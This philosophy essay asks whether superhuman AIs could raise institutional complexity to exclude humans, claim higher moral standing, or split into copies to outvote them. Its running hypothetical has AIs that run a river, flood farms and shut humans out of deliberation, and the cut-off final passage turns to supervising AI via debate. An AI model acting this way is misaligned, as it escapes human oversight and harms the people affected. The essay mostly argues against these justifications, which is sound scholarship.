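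The two views do differ in one respect. If competence means not falling too far behind, humans could lose it as soon as the AIs existed, even if the AIs lived on another continent and changed nothing here. If it means coping, humans lose it only where they have to live under the new institutions, and they could keep it by staying in a region where *d* remained at 70. They might not keep it for long, though, because a valley run on human terms would still get its water from a river that the AIs control, and its inhabitants would have to deal with the AIs whenever they wanted more.

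Wikler's argument is strong because it appeals to consistency. We do not keep our cities simple enough for everyone who could have managed on a farm. Humane governments, he says, leave people who cannot cope as much free choice as is compatible with protecting them. But nobody supposes that these people have a natural right to self-determination that forbids every arrangement disadvantageous to them. If we accept this when others cannot cope, we need a reason to reject it when we cannot. Wikler asks whether we object only because the restrictions would fall on us. On Streiffer's account, he also thinks that our insisting on self-determination might be unfair to the more intelligent because it would burden them. Keeping *d* at 70 for our sake would mean giving up whatever they could achieve with institutions at 500.

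*What Should We Do With People Who Cannot or Do Not Want to Be Protected From Neurotechnological Threats?* (2021) observes that advanced societies seem to require increasing cognitive capacities, while an ageing population may have less to offer. If so, *d* is already rising and average *c* may be falling. Humans could try to raise *c*. *Autonomy and Enhancement* (Schaefer, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) argues that cognitive enhancement could increase autonomy by improving reasoning ability, an element common to many mainstream accounts of autonomy. But *c* would have to rise fivefold, from 100 to 500, and superhuman reasoners could keep raising *d* in the meantime.

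### Political arrangements too complex for humans

Douglas (2015), in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, reports a related argument about politics. He lists five ways in which some people's enhancement might harm others. The last is that it might make harming the unenhanced permissible in more circumstances. Most people think that normal adults may set up political arrangements that children and some cognitively disabled adults cannot understand, and may legally bar children from taking part. By the same reasoning, beings capable of much more sophisticated coordination might have the right to introduce their own arrangements at the expense of ours, even if we could no longer take part effectively. Douglas says only that this "might be thought" and does not endorse it.

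Unlike Wikler's argument, this one does not require anyone to be protecting anyone else. Suppose farmers and townspeople elect a board that sets the rules for the river, and a group of AIs replaces the board with a continuous negotiation over several thousand variables, from snowfall in the mountains to the price of wheat. The AIs might leave the negotiation open to all, in which case the farmers could attend but not follow it, or they might close it to humans to save time. Their reason would simply be that the new arrangement works better, and that they are entitled to organise themselves as well as they can.

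The comparison with children is weaker than it looks. Children are excluded only until they grow up. They also weren't running the political system before adults took it over, whereas the farmers had a working board. Adults with cognitive disabilities are a closer comparison, since many will never be able to use the arrangements in question. But societies may be wrong to exclude them as much as they do. Some of their apparent incapacity may come from the exclusion itself, as when nobody teaches a pupil to handle money because everyone assumes that someone else will always handle it for her. Similarly, if humans made no decisions about the river for a generation, an AI might find them bad at making such decisions and take this as proof that it had been right to exclude them.

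### Losing a vote and losing the claim to reasons

A person can lose some liberties, such as voting, signing contracts or moving about freely, without losing the claim to have others justify their conduct to her. Suppose a man has early dementia and his daughter manages his money. He can no longer sell his house, but if she sells it, he can ask her why, and she can tell him that they needed the money for his care. She would wrong him if she refused to explain because of his condition.

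We can give each activity its own demand. Let *d*₍contract₎ be the ability a person needs to make contracts safely, and *d*₍reasons₎ the ability she needs to take part in mutual justification. If AIs design contracts so intricate that *d*₍contract₎ rises to 500, *d*₍reasons₎ may stay at 70. Some writers on guardianship separate abilities in a similar way. *Competence, paternalism, and public policy for mentally retarded people* questions the legal tradition of treating competence as all or nothing, and argues that limited guardianship laws can give people more freedom without removing the protection they need. In *The Separate Grounds of Competence* (2026), Bromwich and Millum likewise claim that we can respect the decisions of people with marginal autonomy while still protecting them from harm.

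Wikler's argument as it stands therefore neither removes nor secures the claim to reasons. A guardian who restricts someone for her own good assumes that her good matters, and so that she has moral standing. But we also keep dogs away from traffic for their own good without supposing that we owe them a justification. An enhanced majority could be sincerely humanitarian towards us whether or not it believed it owed us a justification, and the difference would matter a great deal to us.

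To extend the argument to the claim to reasons, one would have to show that *d*₍reasons₎ also depends on the institutions. Among the contractualist theories, this is hardest to show for Scanlon's, whose requirement has nothing to do with institutions, and looks easiest for Rawls's, which ties its minimum to full cooperation in society. If this means the society a person actually lives in, and full cooperation there takes an ability of 500, humans fall below the minimum.

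A follower of Rawls has a good answer, however. Neither of Rawls's two moral powers is the same as the ability to operate institutions. A farmer who cannot read the new water contracts can still suggest fair terms for sharing the river and keep to them once agreed. Since Rawls treats skill at applying principles as a natural asset, it would be odd for him to make equal standing depend on having a very high degree of it. On this reading, full cooperation means honouring fair terms. If a society demanded 500 for ordinary business, its institutions would be badly designed, but the people who fell short would still be persons.

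Even if Wikler's argument leaves humans' standing alone, it threatens their access to the institutions where they press their claims. If AIs rebuilt the courts so that only AIs could plead in them, a farmer might be as entitled to an answer as ever but have no way to make anyone give her one. If no institution recognised her claim, it would protect her only from those who would have respected it anyway.

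### Who sets the demand

Gentzel (2023), in *Protecting civil liberties in a cognitively enhanced future*, replies to Wikler on behalf of classical liberalism. Classical liberalism allows competent people to restrict the liberties of incompetent people for their own good, but Gentzel argues that it gives cognitively enhanced people no such authority over normal people. Enhanced people's greater intelligence makes them better at many things without making everyone else incompetent.

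This is a good reply to anyone who thinks of competence as keeping up with others, but it is less clear that it answers the argument about *d*. Wikler can agree that only incompetence justifies restriction, and add that normal adults would be incompetent once the demand had risen above their ability. To resist this, a liberal needs an account of competence that depends less on surroundings. Perhaps a competent person is someone who can understand her own interests and choose in the light of reasons that others explain to her. A traveller who cannot speak the local language may be helpless in a foreign city, but nobody concludes that she needs a guardian, since an interpreter would be enough.

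People already depend on things they do not understand. Hardly any passengers could check their aircraft's software, and few savers could audit their bank. Societies deal with this mostly by regulating airlines and banks rather than by making passengers and savers into wards. So when tasks become too hard for most people, restricting those people is only one possible response, and often not the usual one. Wikler might reply that regulation works because some humans understand aircraft and banks and can warn the rest. This is a fair point, and an AI-run society would need some other check, but that is a reason to find one before resorting to guardianship.

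In *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement*, Bognar (2025) asks what would happen to equality if an enhanced elite arose in a decent liberal state. He assumes that genetic enhancements are safe, beneficial, voluntary and available to everyone. But many citizens distrust the government and scientific experts, so they reject the technology for themselves and their children. Over time, the enhanced become healthier, more intelligent and better at cooperating with one another. The others find it harder to compete for good jobs and form an underclass.

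Bognar thinks the two groups could still have the same civil and political rights. He points out that many countries already have large inequalities in health without similar inequalities in rights. He expects fair equality of opportunity to fail, because people with such different endowments cannot compete on equal terms for positions. But his claim about rights depends on people being "able to participate in social and political life", and Wikler and the argument reported by Douglas cast doubt on whether everyone would be. Bognar shows that a large gap in intelligence need not lead to unequal rights while *d* stays within everyone's reach, but he does not show that it would stay within everyone's reach.

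He regards refusing enhancement as irrational, so he also considers whether the state could treat people who refuse it as incompetent. He answers that this would be impermissibly paternalistic and would soon lead to coercion. These people meet the usual conditions for an autonomous choice, and the state's disagreement with their choice is no reason to declare them incapable of making it. This argument protects a farmer who turns down a brain implant, but it does not yet help one who cannot follow the water contracts, because her trouble comes from the contracts and not from a decision that others consider foolish.

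Bognar also argues that liberals may owe the unenhanced no compensation, since those who refused enhancement brought their disadvantage on themselves. This argument applies less well to humans who fell behind an AI. Most of them would not have refused anything, since there might be no treatment that could have brought them up to its level, and few would have had any say in building it.

Critics who think that equality is mainly about how citizens relate to one another could object that Bognar's two groups would not remain equal citizens for long, because differences in ability would turn into lasting political power and then domination. Bognar takes the objection seriously but argues that a liberal state could prevent this only by interfering with people's private choices about enhancement. He also mentions that the unenhanced might instead come to dominate the enhanced, if politicians exploited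 their distrust. *Enhancement and Civic Virtue*, by Jefferson, Douglas and colleagues, raises a similar danger, that unequal access to enhancement might produce a group with great political skill that uses it to serve its own interests. Such a group would have a motive to raise *d*, because complicated rules favour those who can read them and the group could truthfully say that it had not taken away anyone's vote.

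This points to a gap between Wikler's second step and his conclusion. *d* depends on choices, because somebody designs the contracts, courts and voting procedures, or at least allows them to become harder. Bognar says that in a liberal state, institutions and policies need a public justification acceptable from all points of view. A contractualist would apply the same requirement to the choice of *d*. When the AIs propose to raise *d* from 70 to 500, it is still 70 and humans score 100, so humans are competent even by Wikler's formula. The AIs therefore owe them a justification for the change, and cannot avoid giving one by citing an incompetence that only the change would cause.

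The demand might also rise gradually, from 70 to 75 and then to 80, without anybody proposing 500. Each step would exclude a few more humans, who would then be unable to object to the next one. But everyone a step excludes was competent immediately before it, so each step must be justified to the people it excludes. The hardest case is a child born after *d* has reached 500, who will never be competent by the new standard. A contractualist can say that principles must be justifiable to people in every position they create, including positions that nobody occupies yet. Dismissing the child's objection because she doesn't meet the raised demand would assume that raising it was justified, which is the point in dispute.

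Requiring the AIs to justify the change doesn't forbid it. Institutions at 500 might prevent floods, cure diseases and make everyone richer. Douglas, writing about enhancement in general, compares it with written language and schools, which also brought both harms and benefits but which most of us are glad our predecessors introduced. Humans might therefore have no reasonable objection to some very complicated institutions, provided the AIs kept a simpler procedure for human affairs or supplied advocates whom humans could dismiss. They would have a much stronger objection to a principle that let the AIs stop answering them. The AIs could reply, as Wikler suggests, that maintaining simpler procedures is a burden. But that burden might be only a small delay for an AI, while the farmers would otherwise be permanently excluded from decisions about their own land.

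This reply applies to humans too. If those who raise *d* owe a justification to the people it excludes, then the builders of our own cities owed one to the people who had managed on the farm, and it is doubtful that they ever gave it. To that extent, Wikler's appeal to consistency still holds. We can reject his conclusion about ourselves only if we become more critical of what we have done to others, which might mean simplifying public forms and contracts or paying for more help with them.

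### Standing that depends on who else exists

A relative threshold for standing itself, as opposed to liberties, has the further difficulty that people could lose or regain standing without changing. Suppose the best human scores 150 and the average human scores 100. A threshold of 70 per cent of the best participant's score would be 105, which already excludes the average human, so the threshold must be lower, say 40 per cent, which is 60. Then on Tuesday engineers switch on an AI that scores 10,000, and the threshold rises to 4,000. A farmer who scores 100 and has never heard of the AI loses standing that day and regains it on Wednesday, when the engineers switch the AI off for repairs.

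Some facts about a person can change even though she doesn't. She stops being the tallest in her village if someone taller moves in. Even a legal liberty can reasonably depend on circumstances, as when the police close an icy road to inexperienced drivers. But standing is supposed to limit what others may do to someone, and it would be a poor limit if they could remove it by building a machine. Under a relative threshold, a company that wanted to flood farmland without having to answer for it could do so by commissioning a sufficiently clever AI. Humans would also stop owing justification to one another, since none of them would be a participant any longer, and it is hard to see why a husband's duty to explain himself to his wife should end because of an AI that neither of them has dealt with.

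Someone attracted to the relative view can avoid these results by making participation a relation between two beings instead of a rank within a population. On this pairwise version, A and B are participants for each other if each can follow the other's reasons. This depends only on A and B, so adding a third party doesn't change it. Humans therefore remain participants for one another however many AIs there are. The pairwise version also fits the idea, prominent in Darwall's work, that holding someone to account is something two parties do together.

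A relative threshold depends on how participants compare in reasoning ability, which is different from bargaining power. An AI that controls nothing might reason better than every human, yet a stupid tyrant with an army could dictate terms to it.

Suppose each being can follow a partner of up to twice its own ability. Then A and B, with abilities *a* and *b*, are participants for each other if

max(*a*, *b*) ÷ min(*a*, *b*) ≤ 2.

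Two humans at 100 and 140 pass easily, but a human at 100 and an AI at 10,000 do not, because the AI's ability is 100 times the human's. (Whether humans could follow a superhuman reasoner that took care to explain itself is a separate question.) Under this rule, the AI would owe the farmers no justification for flooding their land. The farmers would also owe the AI no justification for switching it off, which a defender of the AI's privileges may not have intended.

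The rule has the awkward consequence that some humans would not be participants for each other. Someone at 70 and someone at 150 differ by a factor of 2.14, so the second would owe the first no justification, even though both clear the fixed threshold. Allowing a factor of three would fix this case, but the defender would then have chosen the factor to make all humans equals, and an AI could ask why it should accept a number chosen for that purpose.

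### A chain of intermediaries

Although the human at 100 and the AI at 10,000 cannot follow each other, other beings might connect them. Six intermediaries are enough under the factor of two:

100 – 200 – 400 – 800 – 1,600 – 3,200 – 6,400 – 10,000

Each being in the chain can follow its neighbours. The last step is smaller than the others, since 10,000 is only about 1.6 times 6,400. Five intermediaries would not be enough, because they allow only six doublings, which multiply ability by 64, and the gap is a factor of 100.

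Whether the chain makes all eight beings members of one community depends on what a community requires. If every member must be able to follow every other, there are seven overlapping communities of two, and the human shares one only with the being at 200. If a chain connecting any two members is enough, there is one community of eight. The relation "can follow and be followed by" does not settle which requirement is right, because it does not carry over from one pair to the next. The human is a participant for the being at 200, and that being is a participant for the one at 400, but the human is not a participant for the being at 400.

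One argument for a single community is that people often receive justifications through others. A patient may hear the reasons for an operation from her family doctor, who got them from a surgeon, and a litigant may rely on a lawyer and an interpreter. Needing this help doesn't exclude either of them from the moral community. Similarly, the AI could explain the flood to the being at 6,400, which would explain it to the next, and so on until the being at 200 explained it to the farmer. Her objection might not need to go back through the chain, since the AI could presumably understand it directly.

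But the patient can ask for a second opinion, and she can usually find someone who has dealt with both her and surgeons. The farmer can directly question only the being at 200, which cannot follow anything beyond 400 and has to take the rest on trust. Something may also get lost at each step. If each of the seven explanations preserved 90 per cent of what mattered, about 48 per cent (0.9⁷) would reach her. Worse, she might get a clear account that was not the AI's reason for opening the gate, and neither she nor the being at 200 could tell.

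Even a reliable chain would be a bad basis for standing. If the being at 800 ceased to exist, the gap between 400 and 1,600 would be a factor of four and the chain would break. The AI would then owe the farmers nothing, even though neither it nor they had changed. The pairwise version was meant to prevent this dependence on who else exists, and counting everyone in the chain as one community brings it back. An AI that didn't want to answer the farmers' questions could free itself from them by not maintaining the intermediaries. It makes more sense to regard a chain as a way for the AI to fulfil a duty to explain itself. That duty would need some other basis, and if the AI had such a duty, it might have to build the missing intermediaries.

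Without the chain, the pairwise version divides responsibility for the same event in a strange way. Suppose the AI decides to open the gate, and a human engineer who agrees with the decision turns the wheel. The engineer owes the farmers a justification because he and they can follow each other, but the AI owes them none. If a motor replaced the engineer, nobody present would owe them one. Beavers that flood a field also owe nobody a justification, as a defender might point out, but that is because they cannot weigh reasons at all. The AI could understand every objection the farmers made, and would be excused because they could not understand it equally well.

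## The case that superhuman reasoners would rank above humans

An AI that accepted the farmers as participants could still claim to outrank them by appealing to a second threshold, like the one at 1,000 on the invented scale. If it had opened the gate to save its own data centre instead of a city, it would tell them that its loss counted for more than theirs.

The farmers would be outranked but not excluded, because they could still ask why the AI's loss counted for more, and the AI would have to tell them. They would lose their equality with the AI and perhaps some of their protection against it. Philosophers usually call this protection inviolability, which means that others may not kill or seriously harm someone merely because doing so would benefit themselves or a third party.

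### DeGrazia's argument from animals

In his 2012 paper, DeGrazia argues that many people already hold a view that makes a second threshold hard to resist. On this view, sentient animals count morally, but we may use them as resources if we treat them humanely and the benefits are large enough. Persons are nearly inviolable, so we may not sacrifice one for the general good except in an extreme emergency. They have this status because of abilities such as rationality, self-awareness and moral agency.

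DeGrazia then imagines the year 2145, when planned genetic changes have produced a population far superior to ordinary people. Its members typically learn ten to twelve languages. They can easily tell how their biology and upbringing influence their thinking. They are impartial whenever morality requires it, and they judge as well in a crisis as at leisure. Weakness of will is so rare among them that they regard it as a psychological disorder. DeGrazia calls them post-persons because of these abilities, and only then asks whether they would also have higher moral standing.

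Some post-persons think that only they are nearly inviolable, and that they may sacrifice ordinary people whenever doing so would produce the most good overall. Others think that every person has full standing. A few, whose view is unfashionable, cite Bentham and Peter Singer and hold that all sentient beings count equally.

Without saying who is right, DeGrazia claims that post-persons would have about as much justification for ranking themselves above persons as persons have for ranking themselves above animals. Buchanan had objected in correspondence that persons and post-persons can both answer for their conduct, while dogs cannot. DeGrazia replies that dogs are slightly accountable, since we expect a well-trained dog to come when called and not to bite family friends, and we expect a very young child not to hit other children. If so, the line between animals and persons separates a little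 accountability from a lot of it. Post-persons could draw a similar line between their reliable moral judgment and our haphazard judgment. In DeGrazia's view, a great enough difference in degree amounts to a difference in kind.

The dog is a weak example of a lower-ranked participant, because when it fails to come, we train it again or buy a longer leash rather than ask it to reconsider. The child is a better example, because parents offer a three-year-old reasons and sometimes get one back. But this suggests that the child is gradually joining in mutual justification, and it isn't evidence that those who have joined hold different ranks.

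The argument also applies only to people who think persons rank above animals. DeGrazia himself is inclined to give up levels of standing and base standing on interests. A contractualist cannot easily do the same, because she needs to distinguish those who can take part in mutual justification from those who cannot.

### Buchanan's dilemma

In a reply published the same year, Buchanan gives DeGrazia two options. The first is to say that standing rises with every increase in the capacity to answer for one's conduct. There would then be indefinitely many ranks, and a human who scored 101 on that capacity would outrank one who scored 100. DeGrazia himself describes a sliding scale among persons as probably too unpalatable to consider. The second option is to keep a threshold, but then DeGrazia has to say where it is. Buchanan thinks DeGrazia has not done this, and so has not made the case that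 a higher standing is possible.

DeGrazia doesn't need to say whether the higher line falls at 1,000 or 1,050, since nobody can say exactly where the line between animals and persons falls either. But we know what changes at that lower line, where we begin to reason with a being rather than train it, and Buchanan sees no comparable change at a higher one.

DeGrazia's story suggests one candidate, reliability. If an ordinary person judges 80 per cent of difficult moral cases correctly and a post-person 99.9 per cent, then in a thousand cases the person makes 200 mistakes and the post-person makes one. That would be an excellent reason to ask the post-person's advice, or even to let it decide some cases for us, but it is no reason to think that harming the post-person is worse than harming the ordinary person. Similarly, we would rather have a careful surgeon than a careless one, but we do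 not think it is worse to harm the careful one.

None of this tells against someone who thinks that superior beings might have an ability we lack.

### McMahan's figures

McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, imagines supra-persons, whose psychological capacities exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals. Before asking whether they would be more inviolable than we are, he argues against absolute prohibitions to show that inviolability comes in degrees. If torture were wrong whatever the consequences, the least harmful act of torture would be forbidden even to prevent a catastrophe, while a very slightly less harmful act that is not torture might be permitted, though the difference to the victim is trivial. McMahan calls this arbitrary. He concludes that everyone is violable to some degree, but that for normal adult humans the degree is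 extremely low.

He next supposes, for the sake of argument, that we all agree we may kill one innocent person if this is the only way to prevent the wrongful killing of about a thousand others. He then suggests how that figure might change if supra-persons existed.

| Killed | Saved | Number that might justify it |
|---|---|---|
| One person | Persons | 1,000 |
| One person | Supra-persons | 950 or 900 |
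| One supra-person | Persons | 1,100 or 2,000 |

A being could rank below another and still be very secure. If it takes 900 supra-persons to justify killing one human, humans are far better protected than sheep, which people kill for food. But some of DeGrazia's post-persons would sacrifice a human whenever the total benefit was larger. "Higher standing" could mean either of these, or anything in between.

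The figures also combine two advantages that a supra-person might have. Its life might count for more when others are deciding whom to save. If saving 900 supra-persons is as good a justification as saving 1,000 persons, each supra-person counts for about 1.11 persons. Or it might have a stronger right not to be killed. If overriding that right takes 2,000 people instead of 1,000, the right is twice as strong as ours. A single factor could not produce both results, because if supra-persons also counted double when others decide whom to save, saving 500 of them would be enough to match saving 1,000 persons. McMahan gives the numbers only as examples, so the mismatch is not a mistake. But anyone who claims that an AI would outrank us should specify which advantage they mean, because an AI could have one without the other.

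The figures do not show that supra-persons would have a higher standing. McMahan assumes that they would also have a greater capacity for well-being and live significantly longer, which could explain much of the difference. If each person has 40 years left and each supra-person has about 44.4, 1,000 persons and 900 supra-persons both stand to lose about 40,000 years, so someone who simply counted years would think the two groups equally worth saving. An AI might reason brilliantly without enjoying anything, in which case these assumptions would give it no advantage. McMahan concedes that his speculations about supra-persons "prove nothing".

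Contractualists have a further reason for caution, because they do not allow people to add their complaints together. They can still consider how much each individual would lose. Imagine that a human and a supra-person are stranded on separate rocks as the tide rises, and a single boat can reach only one of them. If the human would lose 40 good years and the supra-person 400, the supra-person may have the stronger personal reason to want rescue. The human might then be unable to reasonably reject a principle that sent the boat to the supra-person. She would lose because the supra-person had more at stake, even though the test gave her reasons the same weight as anyone else's similar reasons. People disagree in the same way about whether to rescue a 20-year-old before an 80-year-old, but those who favour the 20-year-old can defend their choice without claiming that younger people have higher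 moral standing.

### Abilities that humans lack

McMahan suspects Buchanan is right about abilities we already have, and that improving them would produce only an enhanced person. But he thinks self-consciousness and the ability to act for reasons emerged when several animal capacities improved together. If so, improving several of ours together might produce something new again. He admits it is hard to imagine an ability we lack that would matter to moral standing, but he suggests two.

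One capacity that might rank supra-persons above humans is libertarian free will, which requires that earlier causes do not settle what we choose. Many people believe that humans have it and that it sets us above animals. Perhaps they are right about its importance but wrong that humans have it, and supra-persons would have it. Another is the ability to experience other individuals' mental states directly while reflecting on them from one's own point of view, which would serve moral agency better than empathy does.

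These suggestions partly meet Buchanan's demand for a description, but it is less clear that they support a higher standing. If the AI had free will and we did not, we might be able to blame it in a way that would not be appropriate for us. If it could feel what a farmer felt as the water came into her kitchen, it would have no excuse for underestimating her loss. Either ability would give the AI more responsibility. It would also entitle the AI to more protection only if protection increased with responsibility, and we do not assume this about one another. Killing a judge is no worse than killing a toddler, even though the judge has far more responsibility.

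Some superior abilities might even count against higher standing. Gray argues that we should understand standing in terms of vulnerability. He expects radically enhanced people to gain direct control over their mental states, perhaps through fibres in the brain that stimulate particular cells with light. Their inner lives might be more valuable than ours, but he concludes that they would rank below us because they would be less vulnerable. Someone who doubts that vulnerability is the whole basis of standing could still accept part of this argument. If an AI could end its own distress in a millisecond and a farmer could not, the farmer's distress would usually be more urgent.

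McMahan calls the view that humans would share the top rank with supra-persons "too congenial to be true". His suspicion is reasonable, since people tend to favour theories that rank them highly. But it is only a reason to examine our arguments more carefully, and an AI would have the same reason to examine an argument that ranked it above us.

### A higher standing that nobody could explain to us

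Agar thinks we should expect to have trouble describing a higher moral standing. If a cognitive ability confers that standing, beings without the ability will not properly understand what they lack. He compares this with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal arithmetic. Someone who really understands the theorem can work through the main steps of the proof, if only slowly. Similarly, if we really understood the reasoning that made someone a post-person, we could do some of it ourselves, and would then be post-persons too, though less capable ones. Our inability to describe a higher standing is therefore weak evidence against it.

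That is not evidence for a higher moral status either, so Agar adds an inductive argument. There are already three levels of status: rocks have none, sheep and toads have some, and persons have more. He also thinks practical reasoning is more like mathematics than like knowledge of English. Someone could in principle know English perfectly, but there is no limit to how much better one could become at mathematics. Since practical reasoning could likewise improve without limit beyond ours, he thinks there is probably a fourth level. The weak thresholds he illustrated with language classes allow for one, but a strong threshold would rule it out. He considers this argument better than the usual case for intelligent life elsewhere, which generalises from a single planet.

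However, an endless scale need not contain endless thresholds. The temperature scale continues past water's boiling point, for example, but water does not boil again at a higher temperature. The three known levels also do not lie on a single scale of practical reasoning. A rock ranks below a sheep because nothing is good or bad for a rock, while persons differ from sheep in being able to give and assess reasons. This pattern suggests, if anything, that a fourth level would require another kind of ability, not just much better practical reasoning.

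Agar also thinks we should defer to sincere beings who reason much better than we do, as weak mathematics students defer to strong ones. This is why he accepts that 0.999… equals 1, though it still seems absurd to him. But most students can follow a short argument for that result. One third is 0.333…, so three times one third is both 1 and 0.999…. Mathematicians also gain nothing by convincing us of it, while an AI that announced its own higher standing would benefit if we believed it. Sincerity would not solve this problem, because people can sincerely believe what suits them. Deference also works only if the experts agree, and DeGrazia's post-persons were divided on the question of higher standing.

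Even if we accepted the whole argument, we would learn only that some higher standing probably exists. We would not know which ability confers it, so we could not tell whether the AI in charge of the river had that ability. Nor would we know what the higher standing would entitle anyone to do. Agar expects the difference to be large because the differences between the known levels are large, but this is a second extrapolation built on the first. The argument does give us some reason not to be certain that persons have the highest possible standing. It may also support caution about creating beings that could outrank us, just as someone can sensibly avoid an unsafe bridge without knowing which bolt is loose. But it could not justify flooding a particular farm. The AI would have to tell the farmers that its losses counted for more, for a reason they could never understand. For most practical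 purposes, that is no better than the reply it would give if it had excluded them from the moral community.

### Who would lose protection

Agar uses the argument to urge caution, and he thinks it would be wrong to create post-persons. He mainly fears what he calls supreme opportunities, in which sacrificing someone would bring a great benefit rather than prevent a great harm. In medical research, for example, we do painful and lethal experiments on monkeys to find treatments for human diseases, but we do not allow such experiments on people, however much we might learn from them.

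Agar considers two explanations of why people have this protection. The first is that they are capable of practical reason. If so, they would keep the protection after post-persons appeared, since they would be as capable as before. The second is that nobody else involved has a higher standing. If so, they would lose the protection when post-persons appeared, and post-persons could experiment on humans as humans now experiment on monkeys. He thinks the second explanation fits better with how we treat beings of lower standing. For example, we feed carrots to rabbits and use monkeys to help patients.

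These examples fit the first explanation equally well, because neither carrots nor monkeys are capable of practical reason in the relevant sense. The second explanation also makes humans' level of protection depend on who else exists, even though humans would still be participants. The second threshold seemed to avoid this awkward result. A contractualist has good reason to prefer the first explanation, because a farmer's objection to a lethal experiment comes from what it would do to her, and that would be the same whether the researcher was her equal or her superior.

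If humans did become easier to sacrifice, it would not follow that creating superior beings was wrong. In *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, Douglas (2013) discusses the fear that enhancement could produce beings with greater moral status than persons, and that this would harm ordinary people by making them less immune to permissible harm. Buchanan had questioned both parts of this fear. Douglas argues that Buchanan's response fails, and responds instead that even if ordinary humans lost some immunity, the overall distribution of immunity across all beings need not get worse.

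Suppose, using numbers in the style of McMahan's, that ten people each have an immunity of 1,000, meaning that others may kill one of them only to save that many. Five of them then become post-persons. Their immunity rises to 2,000, while that of the other five falls to 900. The distribution is now better if what matters is the average, which has risen from 1,000 to 1,450, but worse if what matters is equality or how well protected the least protected person is. Animals have always had much less immunity than any of the ten, so the full distribution was never equal. Whether this response succeeds therefore depends partly on how we should compare distributions.

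Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, replies to Agar. He is sympathetic to the idea that post-persons are possible, but not to the claim that creating them would be wrong. He points out that Agar predicts our fate from that of animals while assuming that post-persons would treat us only in morally justified ways, whereas humans often treat animals in unjustified ways. A fair comparison would be with a world where humans never mistreated animals, and it is not so clear that animals would be worse off there than in a world without humans.

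Douglas adds that good reasons for creating post-persons could outweigh the harm to everyone else. He imagines a god-like observer looking at a world with all the present sentient animals but no persons. Adding persons would make the animals' lives worse, but many of the persons would have rich and fulfilling lives, so adding them would not obviously be wrong. The case for post-persons might be stronger if they began as ordinary people, because those people could benefit from the change.

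The farmers could accept all this and still object. Under Scanlon's test, it would not answer their objection to say that the world now contains more valuable lives, or that immunity is better distributed overall. Someone who hoped to become a post-person would have a personal reason to favour the change, which the farmers would have to take seriously. But if engineers built an AI from scratch, no existing person would gain a higher standing, so there would be no such reason to weigh against the farmers' own. The farmers might find compensation more persuasive. Buchanan suggests that post-persons who were morally much better than us might solve many of our problems, and that this could be worth giving up our place at the top. It would not be worth it if they were better than us only at reasoning.

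### Having more, having something new, and being several

Schwitzgebel's *Superhuman Moral Standing* describes three ways a being might have higher standing than humans. Some bear on mutual justification much more than others.

A being might have higher standing because it has much more of something that already matters, such as pleasure, rationality, or the ability to flourish in friendship, work and play. Schwitzgebel objects that each quality may have a fixed threshold for full standing. We do not normally give people more moral consideration because they feel joy and suffering more strongly. To rank higher, a being might need so much of the quality that it differed from us in kind, as DeGrazia suggests. Or it might have equal standing but deserve more weight in practice because it had more at stake. Of these qualities, only rationality directly concerns the ability to take part in mutual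 justification, and the argument for a fixed threshold already explains why more of it should not raise anyone's standing. Pleasure and flourishing affect what a participant stands to lose, as the supra-person's 400 years did.

On the qualitative route, a being has a property, which Schwitzgebel calls Z, that humans lack and cannot imagine. A sea turtle can feel pain but cannot consider ethical norms, and humans can do both. Another being might do both and also have Z. Someone who thinks standing depends on only one property can reject this route, but someone who thinks it depends on several has no clear reason to believe that humans have them all. Z would concern mutual justification only if it changed how beings give reasons, assess them or answer for what they do. A wonderful form of musical experience, for instance, might make an AI's destruction a greater loss, but it would not give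 the AI a stronger claim to have others justify their conduct to it.

The remaining route depends on how we count persons. Schwitzgebel is attracted to the principle that each person counts equally, but an AI might split into a hundred copies and later merge some of them. He calls such a being a fission-fusion monster, and thinks there may be no definite answer to whether it should count as one person, a hundred or something in between. In *Strange Intelligence* (2026), he also says that individual rights require stable, countable persons.

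This is a serious difficulty for contractualism, because Scanlon's test assigns each objection to a single person. Splitting into copies could decide a case in which the objections were otherwise equal, even though it would not make any one objection stronger. Suppose a farmer and the AI are stranded on separate rocks, with equally strong reasons to want the only boat. If the AI divides itself into five before the tide comes in, one copy's reason balances the farmer's and four are left over, so the AI gets the boat. The AI could win every such case by dividing, although no copy has a higher standing than the farmer. To prevent this, a contractualist would need a rule about when copies count as separate objectors. The rule might require each copy to have a life of its own to lose, which would exclude copies that were soon going to merge again.

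## Whether humans could assess a superhuman reasoner's justifications

Humans could keep taking part in mutual justification only if they could still do what it requires. Defenders of a fixed threshold expect that they could. The pairwise version of the relative threshold would exclude them on the assumption that they could not follow the AI's reasons. Whether they could follow those reasons is partly a factual question, and researchers have begun to collect evidence on it.

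### Five abilities

A participant must be able to do at least five things: make a claim, follow the reason given in reply, check whether that reason is good, change her conduct in light of it, and hold the other party to account. A large gap in reasoning ability threatens some of these much more than others.

The ability to make a claim is the one humans are least likely to lose. A farmer whose kitchen has flooded can say what happened and ask why. A superhuman AI would make this easier, because it could understand a confused complaint better than a human official would. However, if the AI changed the river's flow in a way that slowly made her soil salty, she would still be able to complain but would not know she had a reason to.

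People can follow a reason to different degrees. If an AI diverts a flood onto farms to save a city, people can easily understand that reason, but the forecast behind it may combine millions of measurements in a way that no human could reconstruct. Similarly, most patients can usually follow the outline of a doctor's explanation but not its details.

Suppose the AI asks the farmers to stop pumping groundwater in August because a river bank is close to collapse. They can understand that reason and turn off their pumps because of it. If the AI gives a reason that means nothing to them, they can still turn off the pumps, but then they are obeying the AI and not responding to its reason. They would have their own reason to comply if they had grounds to trust the AI, but they would have to check something to get those grounds.

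Holding someone to account also depends on being able to check what they say. A parliamentary committee can question the governor of a central bank, although none of its members could do her job, partly because other economists can tell them when she is evading a question. If the members could not tell a good answer from a bad one and had nobody to ask, they could still summon her, but they would have to accept whatever she said. So a gap in reasoning ability would do the most damage if it stopped humans from checking what the AI told them.

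### Why checking is easier than finding

Most people need a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633, but a single multiplication confirms that 89 and 97 work. Computer scientists define this difference between finding and checking precisely. A problem belongs to the class P if a computer can solve it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. It belongs to NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Most experts believe that NP contains problems outside P, but nobody has proved it.

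*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) uses the two classes as an analogy for supervising AI. People can show a machine how to do some tasks. They cannot show a robot how to do a backflip, but they can recognise a good one.

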